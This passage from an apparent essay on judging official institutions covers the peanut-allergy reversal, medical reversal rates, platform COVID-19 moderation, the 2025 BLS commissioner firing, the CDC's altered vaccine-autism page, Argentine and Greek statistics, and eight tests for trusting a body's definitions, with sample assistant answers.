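Among children with no reaction at the start, eating peanuts reduced the risk of peanut allergy by 86 per cent, which meant one fewer allergic child for every eight or nine who ate them. A follow-up published in 2024 found that most of the benefit lasted into adolescence. The official advice, which was meant to prevent peanut allergy, had therefore probably caused it in some children.

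Both sides meant the same thing by "allergy", so the error didn't come from a definition. Officials corrected it quickly once the evidence existed, and US guidelines have recommended introducing peanut early to high-risk babies since 2017. The guidelines advise parents of babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy to see a doctor first. An assistant should repeat that warning, because LEAP doesn't show that peanuts are safe for a child who is already allergic.

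### How often do official positions turn out to be wrong?

For "A Decade of Reversal" (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 (40 per cent), supported it in 138 (38 per cent) and were inconclusive in 79. Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, about 13 per cent.

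The two percentages differ largely because Herrera-Perez and colleagues divided by all the trials, including trials of new treatments. Prasad's team found 1,344 articles that tested a new or existing practice, and the 146 reversals are 11 per cent of those.

None of these figures is the probability that a given official position is false, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They have more reason to test the doubtful ones, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial that withholds a treatment when there is good reason to think it saves lives. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers test 40 of those 100 but only 60 of the 900 that do work. Then 40 per cent of the tested practices fail, although only 10 per cent of all practices don't work.

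The bias could also run the other way if many bad practices survive because nobody has an interest in testing them. Many of the reversed practices were habits among doctors that no official body had endorsed. These studies are a good reason to ask whether anyone has tested a treatment in a randomised trial. They give very little reason to doubt findings supported by several independent kinds of evidence, such as the finding that smoking causes lung cancer.

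### When platforms made deference a rule

In April 2020 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, said that anything contrary to the WHO's recommendations would violate the site's policy. The written rules banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. Wojcicki's statement, taken literally, would have prohibited a video of Morawska presenting her evidence.

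In August 2021 YouTube suspended US senator Rand Paul for a week over a video in which he said that cloth masks don't work. His claim was too sweeping, but in April 2020 a video urging everyone to wear a mask would have contradicted the WHO.

In February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, although the evidence had not settled the question. It allowed them again in May, citing the continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Nobody had shown by then that the virus was man-made, and most specialists still doubt it. A laboratory leak is a different claim, because a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but did not rule out a laboratory leak.

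Both companies have since dropped most of these rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, withdrew its COVID-19 misinformation rules in the United States and some other countries in 2023. YouTube retired its last separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, and its parent company told Congress in September 2025 that creators banned under them would have a way to return. YouTube's broader medical misinformation policy, announced in 2023, also relied on guidance from health authorities.

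Such rules had a reasonable justification. Moderators can't assess virology, and by August 2021 YouTube had removed over a million videos with dangerous claims about the virus, including false cures. But a removal rule treats everything an authority says as equally certain, and it suppresses criticism that could help the authority find its mistakes. The rule would also still apply if a government interfered with the authority, as happened with the CDC's altered page on vaccines and autism. An assistant that refused to discuss evidence against an official position would have the same faults.

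### From "they were wrong before" to "don't defer"

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that many successful scientific theories had turned out to be false, so success is a poor guarantee that today's theories are true. The argument from past error is similar. The WHO was wrong about whether COVID-19 was airborne, and paediatricians were wrong about giving peanuts to infants, so we should expect some of their current statements to be wrong too.

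Anyone who was 99 per cent sure of whatever the WHO said should be less sure after its error about airborne transmission of COVID-19. But that error doesn't show who is more reliable. Many of the loudest critics of health agencies in 2020 promoted hydroxychloroquine, which large trials soon found didn't help patients in hospital. Someone who switched to believing those critics would probably have ended up with more false beliefs. Agencies' errors are also easier to find than those of a commentator who never corrects anything, because agencies publish their revisions.

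This reply is much weaker when the alternative is another group of specialists. In April 2020, people could have deferred to experts other than the WHO, such as Morawska's group, which knew more than most clinicians about how particles move through air, or the US and European agencies on hospital precautions. Japan's government accepted airborne spread early on.

A better approach is to judge an institution's confidence separately from its conclusion. The WHO's evidence in March 2020 could support "droplets seem to be the main route", but not the label "FACT". The paediatricians' evidence in 2000 could support a tentative suggestion at most. Someone who adjusted for this would still have given both bodies some weight, but been readier to change their mind.

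Laypeople may find an institution's confidence as hard to judge as its conclusions. But some of the checks need little expertise, such as whether anyone has run a trial, whether comparable agencies disagree and whether the technical document is more cautious than the headline. An assistant with web search can make all three in seconds. In April 2020 it could have answered:

> The WHO says COVID-19 isn't airborne, but its scientific brief is less definite, and the US and European agencies recommend airborne precautions in hospitals. The question isn't settled yet. Opening a window when you have visitors is easy and may help.

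How far to depart from weakly supported advice also depends on how much harm departing from it would do if the advice is right. Opening a window would have done little harm even if the WHO had been correct. A parent in 2000 who gave peanuts to a high-risk baby might have caused a severe reaction, so that parent had a better reason to follow the official advice, even though it was wrong.

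## What changes when a government interferes with its own agencies?

The WHO was wrong about airborne spread and paediatricians were wrong about peanuts, but both were trying to get the answer right. When an agency is politicised, however, office-holders steer its technical output for political ends, and its experts may know the right answer but be unable to publish it.

People often use the same word for milder problems. Pressure gives staff a reason to fear publishing an unwelcome result, though they may publish it anyway. A loss of capacity, such as a cut in the number of interviewers, makes figures less accurate but doesn't bias them in one direction. Falsification means publishing something that the agency's own evidence doesn't support. In the earlier formula for weighing an official denial, pressure may raise $d$, the chance that somebody dictated the statement, while a loss of capacity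 lowers $r$, the agency's reliability when it speaks freely.

### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that US employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad, and that McEntarfer had "faked" earlier figures to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes these posts and notes that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence.

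To support his claim that the BLS had skewed its job figures to help Harris, Trump said it had overstated job growth by about 818,000 up to March 2024 and by another 112,000 that August and September. But the BLS itself published both corrections before the election, while an agency trying to elect Harris would have waited until after it. The larger correction came out in August 2024 and the smaller one on 1 November, four days before the vote.

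McEntarfer also had little opportunity to fake the numbers. Career staff run the surveys, and the bureau works without direction from the Labor Department, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said that the commissioner sees the numbers only after the staff have finished them. Erica Groshen, who was commissioner under President Obama, joined him in protesting. Beach's objection carries more weight because he had no partisan reason to defend a Biden appointee. The free-market American Enterprise Institute also published a commentary, *Lies, Election Lies, and Trump's Statisticians*, that accused Trump of recklessly undermining trust in the bureau.

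### Where the revisions come from

The job figures come from a survey of roughly 120,000 employers, separate from the household survey used for the unemployment rate. Many employers reply late, so the BLS publishes a first estimate based on the replies it has, then revises it in each of the next two months as more arrive. If the late employers hired less than the prompt ones, the estimate falls. Once a year the bureau also checks the survey against tax records that cover nearly all jobs, a check that produced the 818,000 correction.

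Revisions look large because monthly job growth is a small difference between two large totals. Americans held about 158.5 million payroll jobs in August 2025, so a revision of 258,000 was 0.16 per cent of the total. An error of 0.1 per cent would be about 158,000 jobs, more than employers add in many months.

The August 2025 revision was still unusual. Bloom and colleagues rank it 28th in size out of 482 since 1985, and the average revision is about 79,000 jobs. Revisions at least this big have happened about once every 17 months, so it was hardly a sign of fraud. A bureau trying to hide bad news would do better to ignore the late replies.

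### Twenty-five dollars for every dollar?

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy, using an index based on how many newspaper articles mention uncertainty about economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week after.

Other news explains some of that rise. The researchers first subtracted the amount the index usually moves after a large jobs revision, which left 118.4 points. Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, also announced her resignation on 1 August. To allow for this and other events, the researchers counted the news articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty". Of these 253 articles, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, so they attributed 18.6 per cent of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the dismissal.

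Earlier research had linked a 90-point rise in the monthly index to a 1.1 per cent fall in industrial production. Bloom and colleagues applied this to the whole economy, with annual GDP of $31,098 billion, and scaled it from a month to a week:

$$\frac{22.0}{90} \times 0.011 \times \frac{12}{52} \times \$31{,}098\ \text{billion} \approx \$19.3\ \text{billion}$$

The bureau's annual budget is $704 million, so the loss is about 27 times that. The researchers round this to $25 of benefit from preserved trust for every $1 spent on the agency.

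That ratio divides the cost of one event by a year's budget. It isn't a return on funding, because a bigger budget would not have prevented the dismissal. The $19.3 billion depends heavily on how much of the rise in uncertainty the dismissal caused. Another method in the same paper, which compares coverage of McEntarfer with coverage of Kugler, gives $73 billion. Industrial production swings more than the rest of the economy, which would make both figures too high. Comparing one week with the next also can't fully separate the dismissal from other news, such as the tariffs Trump announced on 31 July.

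Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because markets and businesses kept using BLS data and the index doesn't capture many of the data's benefits. Groshen, a co-author, is the former commissioner who protested against the dismissal, which is a reason to check the paper's assumptions but not to dismiss it. The paper makes a reasonable case that distrust of official figures is expensive, but an assistant should present the $25 as an estimate, not a measurement.

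### Fewer staff and a new commissioner

Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, as BLS commissioner, but withdrew the nomination in September 2025. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto is an inflation specialist who joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump chose him. Senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so we can infer little about him from the narrow margin.

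The loss of capacity is harder to reverse. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the BLS and the Census Bureau were hit hard, and that experts warn the agencies can't replace lost expertise quickly. In August 2026 Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour, pressed for a hearing on the lost staff and vacant posts (Heckman, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*, 2026).

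Sampling error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so a survey that loses a fifth of its sample has a margin of error about 12 per cent larger. That is a reason to quote the figure with a wider range, but not to assume that the truth is worse than the official number, because sampling error can make the figure too high or too low.

Nobody has shown that the BLS falsified anything, before or after the dismissal, and there is some evidence that it hasn't. On 5 September 2025, five weeks after the dismissal, the bureau revised its figure for June to a loss of 13,000 jobs. The White House is very unlikely to have ordered that result, so the dismissal is no reason to doubt it. Outsiders can also compare the job figures with state records of unemployment claims and data from private payroll companies.

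### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC said on its "Autism and Vaccines" page that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November it changed the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) gives both versions.

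The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician whose vote had helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr. become health secretary. Kennedy later confirmed that he had personally ordered the new text, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but still described the heading's claim as not evidence-based.

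Kennedy's department defended the November change as a matter of transparency. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations", according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*. The page also cited the Data Quality Act, which the department interpreted as forbidding the old wording.

This defence is partly fair. Most of the research has been on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or on thimerosal, a preservative. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to decide whether the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. But in 2025 Niklas Andersson and colleagues reported on 1.2 million Danish children and found no higher rate of autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of many infant vaccines. An honest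 update could have explained which vaccines researchers have studied most. The CDC instead withdrew a well-supported conclusion without new evidence against it.

Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that after more than a year, Kennedy's own closed-door research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link.

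### Why "not ruled out" misleads

The best-known study of MMR and autism shows the problem with the CDC's standard of proof. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517, or about 1 per cent, received an autism diagnosis. Vaccinated children were 7 per cent less likely to be diagnosed than unvaccinated children. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 15 per cent less likely to 2 per cent more likely.

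The study did not rule out a 2 per cent relative increase in autism risk, which at a baseline risk of 1 per cent would be two extra cases in every 10,000 vaccinated children. It also did not rule out that the vaccine prevents autism, and the data fit that slightly better.

A larger study would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve the problem. If a vaccine has no effect, the interval from a well-run study will still include some increase about 97.5 per cent of the time, however many children researchers follow. The CDC's sentence would therefore be true of almost any harmless vaccine. Since people should expect to read it whether or not vaccines cause autism, it gives them almost no reason to change their minds.

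The phrase "cannot be ruled out" can be useful when few people have studied the question. In July 2020 the WHO wrote that short-range aerosol spread of COVID-19 "cannot be ruled out", and the existing evidence already pointed towards it. To avoid misleading people, anyone who uses the phrase should also say how large an effect is still possible.

### New advisers and rival schedules

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for every child. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued over both changes, and in March a federal court granted an injunction (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026).

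The government appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order was keeping the committee from meeting (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). One of the appeal judges said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The government may well win on that ground, but a ruling about who may appoint advisers would not bear on whether the advisers are right. Trump had issued an executive order on 10 August to reduce childhood vaccination. The executive order doesn't mention autism, though Seitz and Armour report that he publicly blamed vaccines for autism.

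Other bodies now issue their own vaccine recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states did something similar. Florida's government, by contrast, set out to end vaccine mandates in schools. Scientists had already founded the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025 because they were worried about misinformation from the government, according to IFLScience's *Under RFK Jr, CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus On Autism And Vaccines*.

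These bodies read the same studies and sometimes copy one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its conclusion independently. But Kennedy has no authority over them or over other countries' health agencies, so his orders can't explain why they all reject a link between vaccines and autism.

A vaccine schedule also involves more than facts. Denmark recommends fewer childhood vaccines than the American paediatricians do, without claiming that the others are dangerous, because countries differ in which diseases are common and how they weigh costs. An assistant should therefore attribute each schedule to the body that issued it. The autism question needs no such treatment:

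> No. Large studies, including one of more than 650,000 Danish children, have found no added risk of autism from vaccination. The CDC's website has cast doubt on this since November 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the page changed, but no new evidence prompted the change.

If the user asks what the CDC says, the assistant should report the new wording. A model that relies on older training text could misstate the CDC's current position even if its answer about vaccines is correct.

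Researchers don't appear to have tested how chatbots use the changed page. The closest study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), collected 5,400 answers about vaccine safety from six AI systems. The simulated users ranged from strongly sceptical of vaccines to strongly accepting of the evidence, and another model scored each answer from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). This design tests whether an assistant adapts its answer to the user's opinions, but not whether it defers to a government website. The earlier experiments suggest opposite predictions. Qi and Lerman's models barely changed their responses to clearly false health claims, even when the WHO was the supposed source, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models favoured government sources most. The outcome may depend largely on whether the assistant treats the retrieved page as evidence or just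 summarises it.

### Argentina's missing inflation

In January 2007 the Argentine government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics office, INDEC. For years afterwards, official inflation was far below private economists' estimates.

To check official inflation rates, the economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices every day from October 2007 to March 2011 from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate. In Argentina it was nearly three times the official rate. The results from the other four countries make this convincing, because if supermarket websites gave a distorted picture of inflation, the method should have failed there too. Cavallo also collected actual prices, unlike ShadowStats, which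 only adds a number to the official rate.

The false index also damaged other statistics. INDEC used its own price data to set the poverty line, and in the first half of 2013 it put poverty at 4.7 per cent, while researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina estimated that about a quarter of the population was poor. Officials fined economists who published higher inflation estimates, so opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, published them instead. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina over its data. A new government introduced a new price index in 2016, and the IMF lifted the censure that year.

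Someone calculating Argentine inflation since 2000 can therefore use INDEC's index for the early years and again from 2016, but needs another source for the years between, even though INDEC published figures for those years too.

### Greece's accurate deficit

Greek authorities punished a statistician for a correct figure. Greek governments had understated their budget deficits for years, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had repeatedly expressed reservations about the data. In 2010 Greece set up a legally independent statistical agency led by Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF. That November the agency raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 per cent of GDP, and Eurostat accepted the new figure.

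Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit and harming the country, and the courts cleared him of those charges after several rounds of proceedings. But in 2017 an Athens court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty, because he had sent the figure to Eurostat without letting the authority's board vote on it. A board can vote on a convention, but the European rules for measuring deficits already existed and only had to be applied correctly. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing, because its highest court gave no reasons for refusing to refer a question to the EU's own court.

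The Greek statistics chief's conviction was about procedure, and Eurostat's acceptance of his deficit figures is much better evidence of whether they were right. An assistant that found only "Greek statistics chief convicted over deficit figures" could easily infer that he had made the figures up.

### Judging each output

In all these cases, the agency's name was a poor guide to whether a particular statement deserved trust. A better guide is how the agency produced the statement and whether anyone outside the normal process changed it. The revised jobs figure for June 2025 came from a survey that career staff ran in the usual way, while Kennedy, a politician, ordered the CDC's text on autism. His order is a very good reason to discount that text and some reason to check the agency's other statements on vaccines, but it is almost no reason to doubt a CDC chart of food-poisoning cases.

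The extent of the interference can change quickly. In August 2026, newspapers reported that the CDC's new director, Erica Schwartz, had personally told staff to leave two likely measles deaths in Pennsylvania off the agency's outbreak page, according to the physician Jeremy Faust's newsletter article *CDC Director fails first test of independence from RFK Jr* (2026). Experts told the newspapers that it was highly unusual for the CDC to go against a state's determination. Most people would have expected a dispute about autism to leave routine work like counting deaths unaffected. An assistant asked how many Americans have died of measles should now compare the CDC's total with state health departments' reports.

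## What makes an institution fit to define a contested term?

The CDC's page on autism was easy to discount because Kennedy confirmed that he had ordered the change. Usually nobody outside an agency knows who shaped a definition, so people who rely on it have to look for other signs that it deserves trust. Statisticians, trade officials and doctors have published standards for such bodies, which overlap enough to give a short list of tests.

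### What the published standards demand

The ten principles in the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) are the broadest standards. Statistical agencies should choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", explain their sources and methods, and make their figures available impartially. They may also comment when somebody misuses the figures. No court or inspector enforces the principles, although the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* describes a new board that will advise countries on them. Argentina belonged to the Assembly that endorsed the principles in January 2014, while the IMF's censure of its inflation data was still in force. A government's support for the principles is therefore weak evidence that it follows them.

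The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain in *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) why independence matters. Most people who use official figures can't check them, so they rely on the agency's reputation, and the agency has to avoid even the appearance of manipulation. It should therefore control its own staffing and the timing and content of its releases. This guidance has no legal force, but Hart's *Timeless Principles, Timely Action* (2025) reports that agency heads have cited it at their Senate confirmation hearings.

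The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which statisticians call the trust regulation, made much of the guidance binding on 16 agencies and units. Each decides its own methods and must publish them, along with known sources of error and any mistakes it finds after release. Its parent department must let it publish without outside clearance of the content.

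The trust regulation was in force when Trump fired the labour statistics commissioner, but it didn't stop him because it governs how departments treat statistics, not whether a president may dismiss the person in charge. By late 2025 nobody had moved to withdraw it, according to the former US chief statistician Nancy Potok in *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*. Inspectors general must check whether departments comply, but the first required reviews do not start falling due until 10 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025).

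*Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics* (O'Hanlon, 2026) traces how parts of a 2005 code of practice became binding EU law in 2015. The head of a national statistics office has sole responsibility for methods and releases, and may not take instructions from a government. The law must also state the grounds for removing the head, and these can't include reasons that compromise professional independence.

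Even so, a Greek court convicted Georgiou for not letting a board vote on his deficit figure. O'Hanlon, who used to run Ireland's statistics office, thinks the Greek courts misread the code's rule on sole responsibility. Such a rule protects statisticians only if somebody is willing to defend it, and O'Hanlon faults the European statistical authorities for never challenging the courts' reading in public. He also notes that Georgiou had to rely on donations and free legal help for his defence.

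The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires producers to correct errors openly and explain any departure from recognised definitions. The authority can also withdraw a statistic's accreditation, as it did in 2013 with the Retail Prices Index, an older measure of inflation, because one of the index's formulas tends to overstate price rises. Statisticians still publish the index because the payments on some government bonds depend on it, so anyone calculating those payments has to use it even though it is a poor measure of inflation.

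The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more direct reason to ask who may define a term, because its members must normally base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards. Exports can therefore depend on whether a standard counts as international. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for bodies that write international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The Chinese standards committee SAC/TC 265's *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* reproduces the wording on transparency, which requires that interested parties in all member countries have enough time to comment in writing.

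A dispute over the label "dolphin-safe" was decided by whether a treaty was open to new members. US rules refused the label to tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. A regional treaty allowed the label on such tuna if observers saw no dolphins killed or seriously injured. Mexico argued that the treaty's definition was an international standard and that the United States should have used it. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument because countries could join the treaty only by invitation. It did not have to decide which definition was better for dolphins.

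Health guidelines need a further safeguard because they combine facts with judgements about what to do. Under GRADE, a method that the WHO and many medical societies use, a panel first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. It then decides separately whether to make its recommendation strong or conditional, considering harms, costs and what patients value.

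A panel using GRADE in 2000 could still have advised parents to keep peanuts away from babies, but it would have had to tell them that the evidence was weak. But Paul Alexander and colleagues found in 2014 that about 55 per cent of the WHO's strong recommendations under GRADE rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of those recommendations may have been justified, for example where people would probably have died otherwise, and the ratings at least let outsiders see which ones to question.

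### Eight tests

Together these standards suggest eight things that an outsider can check:

| Criterion | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Mandate | A law, charter or treaty gives the body this term to define |
| Competence | The people who made the decision work in the field |
| Published method | An outsider can see each step and knows which one to dispute |
| Protection | Nobody with a stake in the result can change it or punish the people who produce it |
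| Correction | The body has publicly revised its own results, including when that was embarrassing |
| Openness to challenge | Critics can get the data or submit objections, and the body responds |
| Acceptance | Comparable bodies that don't answer to it use the same definition or reach the same finding |
| Purpose | The body made the definition for a question like the user's |

Several of these criteria resemble Goldman's tests for choosing between experts. Mandate and purpose are additions, because Goldman asked whom to believe about facts, not whose definition to use.

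The importance of each test depends on the kind of statement, so the tests don't add up to a score. Mandate matters most for a decision that creates a status, such as a marriage. For a finding of fact, mandate matters very little, and competence and protection matter a lot. Acceptance and purpose matter more for a measurement convention. It makes sense to check purpose first, because a definition can pass the other seven tests and still answer the wrong question.

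O'Hanlon calls professional independence binary. That rule makes sense for governments, which would otherwise argue that a little interference is harmless. But for someone deciding whether to use a figure, protection from interference comes in degrees, and a threat to a statistician's job does much less damage than a minister's edit to the text.

### Capture and how to prove it

An institution needs protection from commercial interests as well as from politicians. It is captured when an interest it is meant to regulate or judge steers it instead. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers one dollar a year and the money goes to ten firms. Each firm gains $10 million a year, so it has good reason to spend a lot on lobbyists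 to keep the rule. A consumer has little reason to spend even an hour reading about it, because an hour of their time is worth more than a dollar.

Stigler's argument explains why capture is likely, but it also makes capture too easy to allege, because a rule that suits an industry may also suit the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss, Daniel Carpenter set a higher standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture has to say what would have served the public, show that the decision moved away from that and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and worked for it.

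By this standard, drug companies' payments to people who worked on DSM-5-TR don't prove capture, because nobody has shown that a company sought a particular change in the criteria and got it.

Philip Morris left much better evidence of intent. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz (2001) used the tobacco company's internal documents to show that in the 1990s it promoted rules of "good epidemiology" under which a study would have to find at least a doubling of risk to count. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, so even a huge, flawless study of second-hand smoke wouldn't have counted. Health agencies didn't adopt the rule, so the company's attempt at capture failed. The CDC's altered page also applied an impossible standard, but to evidence of safety rather than harm.

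Politicisation often involves a visible act, such as a dismissal or an order. Capture by an industry is usually slower, and may need no orders if the staff come from that industry, expect to return to it and share its assumptions. Keeping ministers away from an agency protects it from politicisation, but may leave a captured agency with nobody outside the industry to correct it.

### Four cases

The next table applies the tests to the IAU's definition of a planet, US labour statistics, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, and the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations.

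| Test | IAU on "planet" | Labour statistics before August 2025 | Labour statistics since | CDC page before November 2025 | CDC page since | Terrorist list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes, in astronomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in US law |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer staff | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Published method | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Criteria public, some evidence secret |
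| Protection | Yes | Mostly, by custom | Weaker | Mostly, by custom | No | No |
| Correction | Little record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Slow |
| Openness to challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Limited |
| Acceptance | Wide but disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Varies by group |
| Purpose | Orbits, not geology | Jobs, not hardship | Jobs, not hardship | Vaccine safety | Vaccine safety | Legal status, not conduct |

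The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner changed little in this table. Protection is weaker and the bureau has fewer staff, but the method, the corrections and the access for outsiders remain. An assistant should keep using the figures and watch for changes in those three. It would be a bad sign, for instance, if the bureau stopped publishing revisions or cut off researchers' access to its data.

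The CDC page now fails most of the tests, although the agency's mandate is exactly what it was.

The State Department's terrorist list is authoritative on which groups the US has listed, but it is weak evidence of whether a group attacks civilians. The department has the legal mandate to decide who is listed, and a bank that ignores a listing is breaking the law. But the officials who compile the list also conduct foreign policy, so they have a stake in who appears on it. The list covers only foreign groups, so an American group's absence isn't evidence either way. A listed group has 30 days to go to a federal appeals court, which may rely on evidence the group can't see. Errors can also last a long time. A separate US watch list still included Nelson Mandela in 2008, nine years after the end of his presidency.

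An agency can meet the standard for one figure and fail it for another on almost the same subject. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the CDC since 1987, is one of the 16 units under the trust regulation. It counts measles deaths from death certificates, and nobody outside the unit is supposed to clear its figures. The regulation doesn't protect the CDC's outbreak page in the same way, and the director reportedly had staff leave two likely measles deaths off that page. An assistant could reasonably trust the Center's count of measles deaths and question the count on the outbreak page.

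### Objections to grading institutions

A developer that builds these tests into an assistant grades public institutions on behalf of hundreds of millions of people, though nobody elected it to do so. AI companies also sell to governments and lobby them about regulation, so they have a motive to be lenient with an agency that has power over them. A developer would itself fail the first of the eight tests, because no law or treaty assigns it any term to define.

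This objection is serious, but a developer can't avoid choosing. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that even taking no position favours the stronger side. An assistant that always repeats the government's definition also ranks institutions, by putting the government first. A developer's lack of a mandate is a good reason to choose among existing definitions rather than write its own. The developer should also publish its tests for choosing a definition and have the assistant name the body whose definition it uses, so that users can object to the choice.

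Another objection is that the list favours rich countries. Large surveys, detailed documentation and seats on international committees all cost money. The WTO committee included developing countries' needs in its principles for this reason, and the International Trade Centre's *International standards* discusses the resources countries need to take part in standards bodies. Acceptance is probably the most biased of the eight tests, because the best-known institutions are mostly in rich countries and pay most attention to one another.

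An office with little money can still be good at correcting its mistakes. In 2010 Ghana's statisticians announced that the country's GDP was about 60 per cent higher than earlier figures had shown, because those figures relied on an outdated picture of the economy. The announcement exposed how poor the old numbers were, but an honest office should make such corrections public. A definition that suits rich countries can do badly on the purpose test in poor ones. Under the international definition, unemployment in Niger is estimated at below 1 per cent, largely because few people there can afford to go without work. An assistant that used this rate to compare hardship in Niger and Germany would wrongly conclude that Niger had less of it.

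The third objection is that independence can protect officials from the people they serve. What counts as poverty depends partly on what a society owes its members, and voters have at least as good a claim to decide that as statisticians do. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should not hand large value judgements of this kind to independent agencies.

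Tucker's argument seems right for conventions. A parliament that votes in public to set the poverty line at 60 per cent of median income, and leaves the counting to statisticians, isn't interfering, but a minister who quietly has the line lowered after seeing a bad figure is. So it's useful to check whether the politicians acted openly and before they knew the result. That check doesn't help with findings of fact, since the CDC's text on autism would have been just as misleading if Congress had openly passed it.

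### Other ways to choose a source

A developer could skip the tests and keep a fixed list of trusted sources. This would take little work, give predictable results, and be easy for outsiders to audit. But any sensible list from October 2025 would have included the CDC's pages on vaccines, and they would still have been on it in December unless somebody intervened. Lists also tend to cover whole organisations, which is too crude for the CDC, whose death statistics and autism page deserve very different levels of trust.

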